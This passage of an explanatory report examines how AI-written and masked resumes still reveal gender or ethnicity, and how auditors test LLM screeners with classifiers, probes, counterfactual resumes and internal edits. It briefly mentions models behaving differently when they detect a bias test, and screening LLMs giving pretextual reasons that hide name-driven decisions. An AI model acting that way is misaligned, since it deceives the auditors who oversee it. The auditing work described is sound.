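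The method was also cautious, because the researchers chose the simplest classifier whose error was close to the lowest they found. When clues are weak, that classifier may use no words, so it gives everyone the same rating and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This probably happened often with Qwen3-8B, since even the most frequently selected word appeared in only 6 of the 30 runs. The results are good evidence that these LLMs have no habit as widespread as "Fachkraft" that separates Turkish from German names, but weaker evidence about rare clues.

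### The same effect in English

*Automating inequality?*, a study by a team at Bocconi University in Milan, suggests that the problem is no smaller in English, even though German has an unusual number of gendered nouns. PNAS published it on 16 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six LLMs wrote 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations, and the researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompts. That is an average of 60 resumes per LLM and occupation. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek 3.2, which are much newer and mostly much larger than those in the German study.

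After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier identified the assigned gender 81 percent of the time. Assuming equally sized groups and the same normal curves as earlier, this accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89, close to the German result for GPT-4o-mini.

The clues were more stereotypical than those in German. Antipov reports that the LLMs more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. This may be because the LLMs had more to invent. When the Bocconi team supplied detailed information about education and experience, the differences in content shrank. The German prompts already included dozens of questionnaire answers, but these details did not prevent gendered word choices, because choosing between "Fachmann" and "Fachkraft" doesn't require inventing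 anything.

Text this revealing could matter to an employer who trains a hiring classifier on biased past decisions. Under the R² rule, with an AUROC of about 0.90, roughly 45 percent of an old penalty would remain after masking, compared with about 30 percent for the American IT resumes. But this applies only if the past resumes contained the same AI-written clues. A classifier trained on resumes from 2015 would not have learned to penalize the words that a 2026 chatbot tends to use, unless those words were already more common among women.

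### Resumes that people write themselves

Neither experiment shows how often a classifier could correctly predict the gender of real applicants. Bot Mutiny notes that the 81 percent figure concerns experimental text and the gender the researchers assigned to it. The best figures for people's own writing still come from real resumes and biographies, where classifiers were right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time when men and women were roughly matched on occupation.

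The German resumes were unusually uniform because every resume in a set came from the same LLM and prompt, so one consistent word choice was enough to separate the groups. A real applicant pool contains resumes written by several LLMs, LLM drafts that applicants edited, and resumes that applicants wrote themselves. If many men in that pool had chosen "Fachkraft" on their own, the word would reveal much less about gender.

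The experiments also leave out most of the details that reveal gender in real resumes. The German men and women had identical skills and preferences, but real men and women differ in their colleges, hobbies and specialisms. If an applicant gives an LLM both a name and a real career history, the resume may reveal gender through both the career details and the text the LLM writes in response to the name.

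AI help could also make gender harder to infer from resumes. Qu and colleagues found that gender was harder to predict from more standardised kinds of writing, and an LLM that isn't told who the applicant is may standardise men's and women's wording alike. The German researchers consider it an open question whether the effect would persist, weaken or grow when people write with varying amounts of AI help.

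They advise applicants to leave their names out of the prompt. A name that isn't in the prompt can't influence what the LLM writes, though a mention of a women's college or a netball team still might. For the same reason, a hiring platform should delete the name before an LLM rewrites the application rather than afterwards.

### Scores that cancel out on average

The Bocconi team also had LLMs score the resumes. Across all occupations, women and men received almost the same average score. But women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10 percent of the jobs, according to Antipov, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80 percent.

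Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that differences between jobs explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. *Fragile preferences* reports that some of those studies found little or no gender bias, others found a preference for men, and more recent ones favoured women. A researcher who tested mostly engineering jobs could well get a different answer from one who tested mostly nursing jobs. The choice of jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the studies also used different models, and several that asked a model to choose between two resumes found a preference for women.

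The Bocconi team's results also changed. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) preregistered a plan to tell the LLM that the job seeker was a woman, tell it that the job seeker was a man, or leave gender unstated. In a December 2024 seminar abstract, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues reported that LLMs discriminated against women, and more so when LLMs both wrote and screened the applications. The published study's average is close to zero, possibly because the study used newer models.

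Small gaps in scores can affect who gets an interview. In a simulation, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be shortlisted. If half of all applicants passed and scores followed a normal curve, men's and women's average scores would differ by only about 0.12 standard deviations. With the same score gap, an employer that took only the top tenth would shortlist 11.1 percent of men and 9.0 percent of women, so a woman's chances would be about a fifth lower than a man's.

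These differences do not show that LLMs infer gender from masked resumes and act on it. Antipov reports that an LLM could score the same document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender from female to male. In that case the LLM used the stated gender, which masking would prevent. The wording that the LLMs had chosen for men and women also affected the scores, and that effect would remain after masking. But the screening LLM might score some descriptions higher than others without connecting them to gender, and women would still lose points.

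According to Carrasco Farré, telling the LLMs to be gender-neutral changed very little, but telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, regardless of occupation.

### Salaries

When the researchers stated the applicant's gender, the LLMs recommended salaries that were 1.6 percent lower for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. When the researchers signalled gender with a first name instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

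*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave LLMs identical resumes under different names. The LLMs rated women as more qualified and were up to three times more likely to hire them, yet recommended lower salaries for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for a man. An auditor who looked only at hiring decisions would have concluded that the bias was against men. In both studies the LLMs were given a gender or a name, so neither result shows what they would recommend for a masked resume.

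### Summaries written for the employer

If an employer's software summarises resumes before anyone reads them, even an applicant who wrote theirs without AI may be judged on AI-written text. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether such summaries change with the applicant's name. They built 1,073 resumes from anonymised career histories and official American descriptions of job tasks, and matched them with real job adverts. Four LLMs then summarised each resume under eight names, one for a man and one for a woman in each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), producing 982,656 summaries.

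Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The prompt called for neutral references such as "they", and the LLMs nearly always used them. They left the first name out of 99.6 percent of the summaries and never included a surname or a gendered pronoun.

On average, the name made almost no difference. The groups' summaries differed by less than one word in length and by less than 0.01 in positive tone, on a scale from −1 to 1. The facts also stayed largely the same. The fourth sentence varied more, but mainly in a few extreme cases, especially with the three open-weight models.

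When LLMs made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, the name sometimes changed the result, but not consistently in favour of any group. Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability". Suppose an LLM judges 1,000 applicants twice, once from summaries written under men's names and once from summaries written under women's. If 30 applicants pass only as men and another 30 pass only as women, the name has decided the outcome for 60 people, but an auditor who compares the two pass rates will find them identical.

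It is less clear that these changes have to do with gender or race. The researchers ran each prompt twice with the same name to measure random variation in wording, and found that the summaries differed slightly more when the name changed. But almost any edit to a prompt can alter what an LLM writes, and replacing Emily with Claire might have as much effect as replacing Emily with Greg. If the changes are inconsistent, a leakage classifier could learn little from them, because it needs wording that differs between men and women in the same way across many resumes, as the use of "Fachkraft" does.

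## How can one test whether a screening model acts on an inferred characteristic?

A leakage classifier can show that masked resumes still reveal gender, but it does not test the screening model. Evidence about the screening model has to come from that model's answers, internal numbers or scores.

### Testing the text and asking the model

An employer can train a leakage classifier on some of the masked resumes and test it on the rest. Resumes from the same person must go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the classifier can do well by recognising the person. A high AUROC shows that gender is recoverable, but a low one may only mean that the classifier was too simple. Parasurama and Sedoc's BigBird model, for example, used clues that word counts did not capture.

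Neither result shows what the screening model does. For example, a screening model that treats "Fachkraft" and "Fachmann" as synonyms would miss most of what the classifier in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* detected in GPT-4o-mini's resumes.

If the screening model is an LLM, the employer can show it a masked resume and ask for the applicant's gender or ethnicity. This should happen in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't affect the score. A correct answer shows that this model can recover the characteristic. But the question also directs the model to clues it might not use when only scoring the resume.

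Refusals are also hard to interpret, because an LLM may decline to guess even when it has detected the clues. If forced to answer, the model will name a group even for a resume with no clues. Including some neutral resumes shows how often that happens. Even a confident guess may have little effect on the decision, as in the experiment with Chilean surnames.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe tests for inferred gender without asking the model about it. An LLM represents each word or word fragment as a long vector, which it recalculates in each layer. The tester gives the model masked resumes with the employer's usual scoring prompt, saves the vectors from one layer just before the model gives its score, and trains a classifier to predict gender from them. If the classifier works on new resumes, the model encodes gender while scoring.

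However, the probe may have learned the association with gender itself. Suppose the vectors record the name of each applicant's college but nothing about who attends it. A flexible probe with enough training data could memorise that applicants from Newnham and Wellesley are usually women. It would then predict gender well, even though the model had never connected those colleges with women.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model has learned or the probe's own memorisation. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a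 probe could only succeed by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the large neural network can learn almost anything, so its 97.3 percent score is little evidence about ELMo. To adapt this test to hiring, a tester could randomly assign each college to group A or group B and train the probe to predict the group. If the probe learns the random groups nearly as well as it learns gender, its success with gender is weak evidence about the screening model.

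*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but argues that control tasks, which assign each word a fixed random label, are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best a probe can do is memorise the labels. In hiring, a simpler safeguard is to test the probe on resumes from colleges absent from its training data, where memorised college names can't help.

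Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what it encodes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on artificial tasks in which some property of the text was random and useless for the task. Probes still recovered that property with accuracy well above chance. A failed probe doesn't show that the property is absent, either. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often draw this conclusion, although the information may be there in a form that the probe can't read.

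### Attributing the score to words

Attribution methods divide a model's score among the words that produced it. Parasurama and Sedoc used one such method, SHAP, to find which words contributed to a gender prediction, and it can do the same for a hiring score.

When two terms on a resume carry the same information, their measured effect on the score depends on the method. Suppose a resume scores 70 if it mentions netball, a women's college or both, and 74 if it mentions neither. If a resume mentions both, an auditor who deletes one term at a time finds no change and concludes that neither matters. SHAP averages each term's effect over the orders in which the two could be added. Each term lowers the score by four points if added first and by nothing if added second, so each gets −2.

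Attribution can identify words worth testing, but a negative value for "netball" doesn't show whether the model associated it with women, treated it as irrelevant to the job, or had learned to prefer some other hobby. To find out, a tester still has to change the word and compare the model's outputs under different conditions.

### Counterfactual resumes

In a counterfactual test, the tester makes two versions of a masked resume that differ only in a proxy and has the model score both. If the scores differ consistently, the proxy affects the score. The cause is easier to identify when the tester changes as little as possible. One of the resumes Tan and colleagues used for Indian women listed English and Tamil as languages, playing the veena in an Indian orchestra, singing at temple prayers and an interest in Tamil poetry. A lower score for that version would not show which of the four lines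 mattered, or whether the cause was ethnicity, gender or religion.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, combined a counterfactual test with a check on whether the models could recognise real differences between candidates. They collected 186 job adverts, mostly in technology and sales, and had LLMs write resumes that met exactly the required qualifications. In some pairs of resumes, one candidate had one, two or three more qualifications than the other. In others, the candidates were equally qualified but their resumes were worded differently.

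The researchers gave each candidate in a pair of equally qualified candidates a name, award or role that signaled a group. For software engineers, the roles included "President, Black Men in Computer Science Association" and "Chair, European Computer Science Society". Nine LLMs compared the pairs in random order and were told to abstain if the two candidates were equal. The table shows how often the LLMs chose a candidate from each group when they should have abstained.

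| Group of the chosen candidate | Names | Awards or roles |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 12% | 25% |
| Black men | 11% | 24% |
| White women | 11% | 22% |
| White men | 10% | 14% |

Names had little effect on which group the models chose, but when awards and roles indicated a candidate's group, the models chose White men much less often than any other group. They also chose White men least often when they had to choose a candidate, though GPT-5 chose the groups at almost equal rates. According to an appendix, the models chose White software engineers more often than Black ones when they could abstain. But the appendix gives identical race and gender figures for that job for each of the nine models, which suggests a copying error.

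The models may have marked down the resumes for White men because the invented entries looked odd or exclusionary, rather than because of race or gender. Professional associations for Black engineers and for women are common, but one of the invented awards for White men came from a "European Men's Professional Association". The small differences with names fit this explanation. Most of the awards and roles also name the group outright, so the experiment provides less evidence about subtle proxies such as netball.

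A model may show no bias between equally qualified candidates because it often fails to respond to differences of any kind, so a finding of no bias needs checking with pairs whose qualifications differ. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96 percent of the equal pairs for software engineers. But across all the jobs, when one candidate had one more qualification, it chose that candidate only 44 to 50 percent of the time, and nearly all its errors were abstentions. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained about as often on the equal pairs but chose the stronger candidate 87 to 93 percent of the time, so its abstentions are better evidence of fairness.

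### Rival explanations for a changed score

A score can change for reasons unrelated to an inferred characteristic. The simplest is noise, since an LLM may score the same resume differently on different runs. To control for this, testers can submit identical resumes several times and check whether changing the proxy shifts the score by more than it varies between those runs.

For yes-or-no decisions, one can also count the changes in each direction. If 20 resumes get a different decision when netball replaces rugby, noise alone should produce about ten changes each way. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired decisions, is based on this comparison.

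Models may also favor resumes with extra text, as they did in the Singaporean and Australian experiments. A tester can control for this by giving every version a section of similar length and substance, and by comparing groups with each other instead of with a shorter baseline. Keita and colleagues checked length afterward. Their men's versions averaged 3.9 characters shorter than the women's, and men still got higher salary estimates in the pairs where the man's version was the same length or shorter. When a model compares two resumes side by side, the tester should also present them in both orders and allow ties. Chen and Xiao showed that a forced choice can make a trivial preference look like severe discrimination.

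When two cues change together, a statistical adjustment may fail to separate their effects. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, men and women had different names and also different descriptive phrases. The researchers first found that variation among the phrases explained at most 0.3 percent of the variance in the salary gap. This result did not rule out the phrases as a cause, because they varied only within each gender's set, so the check could not detect an effect of the difference between the two sets.

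The effective control was to vary the name line and the phrases separately. With the ordinary recruiter prompt, the name line accounted for 59 percent of the gap for DeepSeek, 36 percent for Llama and 32 percent for Mistral. The phrases accounted for the rest.

Job relevance is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A robotics club, for example, may help an application because it suggests technical skill. One control is to keep the activity the same and change only whom it is for, such as by replacing "captain of the women's cricket team" with "captain of the men's cricket team". Another is to repeat the test for different kinds of jobs, as Tan and colleagues did, but this can't rule out the effect of qualities that almost every employer values, such as leadership.

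A tester can also state the characteristic explicitly. Suppose a resume scores 74 with robotics as a hobby and 70 with netball. The tester then adds to both versions that the applicant is a woman. If both now score 70, netball had probably lowered the score by suggesting a woman, and it has no further effect once the resume states the gender. If the scores remain 74 and 70, the model was probably responding to the hobby itself. The method can fail if stating the gender makes the model avoid bias more than it normally would, for instance because it detects a test for bias.

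### Removing the characteristic from the model

The most direct test is to edit the model's internal numbers while keeping the resume unchanged. If the model uses its estimate of gender, removing that estimate should change its decisions.

The tester first averages the vectors for resumes that signal women and for resumes that signal men. The difference between the two averages, divided by its length, is a vector **u** of length 1 that points from men towards women. To remove this direction from a resume's vector **v**, the tester computes

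**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u**)**u**,

where the dot product **v** · **u** measures how far **v** extends along **u**. This operation is called a projection.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and the averages are (8, 9) for women and (2, 1) for men. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so **u** is (0.6, 0.8). A woman's resume has the vector (7, 6). Its dot product with **u** is 4.2 + 4.8 = 9, and subtracting 9**u** leaves (1.6, −1.2). A man's resume has the vector (4, 2). Its dot product with **u** is 4, and subtracting 4**u** also leaves (1.6, −1.2). The edited vectors are identical because the original vectors differed only along the gender direction.

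If the model's score is 60 + 2*x* − 3*y*, where *x* and *y* are the two numbers, the woman scores 56 and the man 62 before the edit. Afterwards both score 66.8. The edit removed the gap, so the model was using this direction. If the score is instead 60 + 4*x* − 3*y*, both applicants score 70 before and after the edit. A probe could still tell their original vectors apart, so this model encodes gender, but the score does not depend on it.

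In the first case, the edit also raised both scores above anything either applicant had before. A gentler version moves every resume to the midpoint between the groups:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**.

Here *b* is 7, the midpoint between the average positions along **u** for women (12) and men (2). Both applicants now get the vector (5.8, 4.4) and a score of 58.4, which lies between their original scores.

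Real models have thousands of dimensions, and any large edit can damage them. *Amnesic Probing* therefore compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. Removing 585 directions that encoded detailed parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 12.3 percent. Removing 585 random directions cut it to 56.5 percent, so much of the damage would have occurred whatever the directions encoded. The researchers then gave the correct parts of speech back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7 percent, which suggests that the edit had removed little else that mattered for predicting words.

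The same experiments include a clear case of a model encoding information that it does not use. A probe was right 85 percent of the time about whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. The removal lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the harder task of predicting a word that BERT could not see.

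*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) applied such edits to two small LLMs. The models decided on university admissions and job offers from short invented profiles in which only the name signalled race. For Gemma 2B, the researchers searched for a 500-dimensional part of its 2,048-dimensional vectors that carried information about race. They replaced that part of one applicant's vector with the same part of another's. In up to 85 percent of admissions cases and 84 percent of hiring cases, Gemma made the decision it would have made if the names had been swapped. This is strong evidence that it used the racial information in the names.

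When the researchers deleted the 500 dimensions in the hiring task, Gemma rejected every applicant. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect. Because no one was accepted, a test that measured only the difference between racial groups would have found perfect equality. Replacing the 500 dimensions with their average across applicants worked better. On a disparity scale from 0 to 50, it reduced Gemma's score from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring and from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions, with only a small rise in acceptances.

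An edit may also fail when the prompt changes. The averaging that Nguyen and Tan had used successfully on admissions profiles written as sentences cut the acceptance rate from about 41 percent to 4 percent when they presented the profiles as bulleted lists. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found similar sensitivity when studying whether LLMs recognise that they are being tested. Directions calculated from different prompt wordings on identical tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for the same wording on different tasks. Noël didn't study gender or race, but the result suggests calculating the direction from many prompt wordings, including the employer's own.

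### Hiring decisions before and after an internal edit

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, combined counterfactual resumes with edits to LLMs' internals. They gave the models 111 real resumes from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. In most tests, the versions of a resume differed in the name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

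With short prompts, the warnings kept the gaps between groups small. The researchers then added text from Meta's public careers page. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same resumes. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning first, the gaps disappeared but returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective.

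Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's page, which Karvonen and Marks suspected was the cause, made little difference, and the models showed the same preferences with text from General Motors and Palantir. In Nguyen and Tan's tests, however, Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants, and a Llama model hired Asian applicants most often and White applicants least often.

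To test whether models infer race without names, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the resumes and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students were White. Howard and Georgetown are in Washington, Morehouse and Emory are in Atlanta, and the researchers judged all four to have broadly similar academic standing. With Meta's text in the prompt, open-weight models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Across this test and a separate test of selective hiring, the largest racial gap was 7.6 points.

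The researchers acknowledge that the college on the resume could have affected the results for reasons other than race, because a college also suggests prestige and academic focus. Morehouse is also a men's college, so the comparison doesn't isolate race.

The internal edit helps separate these explanations. Karvonen and Marks calculated directions for race and gender from a different dataset of short invented scenarios. They rescaled the directions and applied the midpoint formula to every word fragment in every layer of four open-weight models. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the college test. Editing a direction unrelated to colleges thus removed most of the effect of naming a college. This is the best evidence so far that a screening LLM can infer race from an anonymised resume and act on that inference.

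This test isn't conclusive. The race direction may also carry associations with prestige or disadvantage, and editing random directions by the same amount would show how much of the change any edit of this size produces. The edit also affected more than the gaps. In the setting with company text, Gemma 3 12B's overall interview rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Raising the disfavoured half of the candidates to the level of the others would have added at most about 7.5 points, because the largest gap in the study was about 15 points. The same model lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, while Mistral lost only 0.1. Unlike Nguyen and Tan's edit, this one transferred to new prompts, perhaps because the scenarios were more varied.

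The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at the 63 resumes on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the name, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. It accepted one resume under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of progressively responsible experience, but rejected it under the name Todd Baker, citing its outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

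This check used resumes with names, so it doesn't directly show what a model's reasoning would contain when only a college suggests a candidate's race. But if a model doesn't mention a characteristic that a name makes obvious, then its failure to mention an inferred one doesn't show that it ignored it. Castleman and colleagues similarly saw models acknowledge that two candidates were equally qualified and then choose one for "better formatting", although the formatting was alike.

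Karvonen and Marks also tried attributing decisions to features inside the models. Models whose yes-or-no answers depended on more features related to race or gender seemed to become more biased when the prompts were made realistic. But Karvonen and Marks tested too few models, and could have run the analysis in too many ways, to draw a firm conclusion.

These internal tests require access to the model's internal numbers, so an outsider can't run them on most commercial products. Karvonen and Marks could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only through their answers. An employer without that access has to rely on well-controlled counterfactual resumes or ask the vendor to run the internal tests.

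### From scores to group outcomes

The simplest test of outcomes is to compare shortlisting rates between groups, which requires no access to the model. This can show a disparity but not its cause. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) proposes dividing the gap into the part that arises through qualifications and the part that arises through proxies for group membership.

Suppose women's resumes average 64 points and men's average 70. The women's resumes would average 68 if they had the men's typical qualifications, 65 if they kept their own qualifications but had the men's typical proxies, and 70 if they had both. Changing the qualifications adds 4 points if one changes them first and 5 if one changes them second, so their share of the gap is the average, 4.5 points. Changing the proxies adds 1 point if one changes them first and 2 if one changes them second, so their share is 1.5 points.

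This can reveal a penalty that doesn't show up in group averages. In the earlier example, the average scores were equal because the model deducted four points from women who had earned four more than men. Here, the qualifications would contribute +4 and the inferred gender −4.

The method needs resumes in which qualifications and proxies occur together as they do among real people. Yu and colleagues generated 60,800 resumes from American population statistics for five occupations, with education and experience as the qualifications and names and addresses as the proxies. They tested eight models and found five patterns of discrimination that the overall gaps did not reveal. Extending this to masked resumes would require data on how hobbies, colleges and languages vary between groups. It would also require deciding which of these count as qualifications, as Tamil would for a firm with clients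 in Chennai.

### Which test supports which claim

| Test | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage classifier on masked resumes | Recoverable | Whether the screening model picks up the same clues |
| Asking the model to guess | Recoverable by this model, and encoded when someone asks | Whether the model makes the same inference while scoring |
| Probe with a control task | Encoded | Whether the encoded characteristic affects the score |
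| Attribution of the score to words | None of the four directly; it identifies words that may act as proxies | Why those words matter |
| Counterfactual resumes that vary a proxy | Used, if controls rule out noise, extra text and job relevance | Whether the model responds to the characteristic or to something else the proxy suggests |
| Removing the characteristic from the internal numbers | Used, if random edits don't have the same effect | Whether the edit also removed something else |
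| Comparing groups' scores or shortlisting rates | Outcome disparity | Whether qualifications, proxies or both caused it |

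## What does masking achieve, for human readers and for models?

A name is the clearest sign of gender on most resumes, and often of ethnicity too, and software can easily delete most names. A model that recognises first names could reproduce nearly all of an old penalty against women from the names alone. In the American IT resumes, about 30 percent of that penalty would remain after names, gendered words and hobbies were removed. Masking also prevents the direct responses to names that some LLM audits found, and it works with any product because it needs no access to the model. It also limits what recruiters see if they read the masked versions of shortlisted resumes.

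### Trials with human recruiters

Anonymous applications helped women and applicants of non-Western origin get interviews in Gothenburg, Sweden. In *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007) studied 3,529 applicants for 109 municipal jobs there from 2004 to 2006. In two city districts, applicants described their education and experience on a form that left out their name, gender, origin and school. In a third district, which hired as usual, women were 6 percentage points less likely to get an interview than men with similar qualifications, and applicants of non-Western origin were 9 points less likely than similarly qualified Swedes. Neither gap was statistically significant in the districts that used the anonymous forms. The researchers estimate that anonymity raised both groups' chances of an interview by about 8 percentage points.

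Women also received more job offers under the anonymous procedure, but non-Western applicants did not. Discrimination may have returned at the interview, but that is hard to tell from only 167 offers. The city did not pick the districts at random, so differences between them could explain part of the result. The third district's personnel office had been sceptical of anonymity because it expected the method to hinder its work on ethnic diversity.

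The city of Helsinki made hiring anonymous for 13 job titles in 2020. Its personnel department hid names, addresses, ages, language skills, schools and the exact dates of past jobs, but passed on applicants' motivation letters. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) compares these jobs with the city's other vacancies before and during the pilot. Overall, 4 percent of applicants with foreign-sounding names got an interview, compared with 8 percent of those with Finnish-sounding names. The pilot raised the foreign-named applicants' chances by about 5 percentage points relative to applicants with Finnish-sounding names, enough to close the gap. It had no clear effect on women's chances.

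The estimated effect on hiring was at least as large, which is surprising because only 62 of the 2,773 applicants for the pilot jobs were recorded as hired. Hiring records were also missing more often for those vacancies, so the size of this effect is doubtful. The estimates for interviews may be too low, because the researchers could confirm anonymity in only 44 of the 99 vacancies. In their first 11 months, people hired through the pilot earned about 1 percent more than others and stayed about as long, but the samples were too small to rule out a real difference in either direction.

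In France, anonymity had the opposite effect. For *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) worked with the public employment service, which invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part. Of these, 1,005 firms, or 62 percent, accepted, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments. The researchers randomly assigned each vacancy to receive either ordinary resumes or anonymous ones, which lacked the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. Minority candidates were people who were born abroad or to immigrant parents, or who lived in deprived neighbourhoods, according to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*.

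Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary resumes, and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the firms that volunteered already interviewed and hired more minority candidates than the firms that declined, and anonymity stopped them from doing so. Second, recruiters at these firms gave less weight to an interrupted work history when they knew that a candidate belonged to a minority, and anonymity removed that context.

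The loss of context could hurt minority candidates, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of them and a fifth of the other candidates have a gap in their work history. Recruiters who can see names deduct 2 points for a minority candidate's gap and 6 for anyone else's. The average deduction is then 1.0 for minority candidates and 1.2 for the others. If anonymity leads recruiters to deduct 5 points for every gap, the averages become 2.5 and 1.0, so minority candidates do much worse even though recruiters treat every gap alike.

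An Australian experiment also found that anonymity removed an advantage, in this case for women. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 public servants to shortlist five of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. One group saw CVs with numbers instead of names. Two other groups saw the same CVs with names, but a candidate called Gary Richards in one group was called Wendy Richards in the other. A woman's name made a CV 2.9 percent more likely to be shortlisted than the numbered version, and a man's name made it 3.2 percent less likely. If these are relative changes, as the wording suggests, they are small, because the average candidate had a 31 percent chance and 2.9 percent of that is less than one percentage point.

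The largest difference was for an Indigenous woman, who was 22.2 percent more likely to make the shortlist when participants could identify her. Participants knew they were in a study, so they may have been more careful about diversity than in real hiring. However, excluding those who guessed the study's purpose didn't change the results.

These trials conflict less than they seem to, because hiding names stops recruiters both from marking minority applicants down and from giving them an advantage. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of the field, reports that the eight organisations in a German trial included examples of discrimination, of affirmative action and of neither, and that the effects of anonymity differed accordingly. Voluntary schemes are therefore a poor guide to compulsory ones, since the managers who opt in may differ from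 those who don't. When Helsinki let managers choose after the pilot, those who opted for anonymity were younger, more often men and more often Finnish-speaking than the rest.

Announcing that applications will be anonymous can also change who applies. The Helsinki pilot attracted more applicants, and women's share of them rose by about 6 percentage points, while the share with foreign-sounding names may have fallen. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) found in an online experiment with a simulated job market that hiding gender and age led more people who didn't fit the stereotype for a coding task to apply. An employer could gain this benefit even if masking didn't change how its software scored anyone.

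### How a model differs from a recruiter

In Gothenburg, anonymous applications closed the interview gaps even though about 11 percent of the forms named the applicant's place of education, against instructions. Recruiters can often work out a candidate's group when asked, as the volunteers in Singapore did for Tan and colleagues, but they may not do so while reading a pile of applications. If their bias is mostly a reaction to obvious cues, removing those cues may be enough to close the gaps.

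A trained model can learn from cues too weak for any recruiter to notice. Suppose recruiters deducted a point from every woman's score, and 4 percent of women and 3 percent of men use the word "carefully". In a balanced pool, 57 percent of the people who use the word are women, so its users would lose 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.50 for everyone else. Nobody could spot a difference of 0.07 points by reading 40 resumes. But among 100,000 resumes, 3,500 contain the word. If the recruiters' scores also vary by about a point for reasons the resumes don't show, chance would typically shift the average for those 3,500 by only 0.02. A hiring classifier can pick up this pattern and thousands like it, and apply them to every applicant.

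The trials are therefore better evidence about how masking affects the recruiters who read a shortlist than about how it affects the software that produces it. But their finding that masking can remove an advantage as well as a penalty may also apply to the software. For example, the commercial LLMs that favoured Black candidates and women in Karvonen and Marks's tests would probably have selected fewer of them without the names.

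### Masking before training or only before scoring

An employer that trains a classifier on its own past decisions can mask the training resumes, the resumes the classifier scores, or both. Masking both can leave more of a penalty from those past decisions in place than masking only the resumes the classifier scores.

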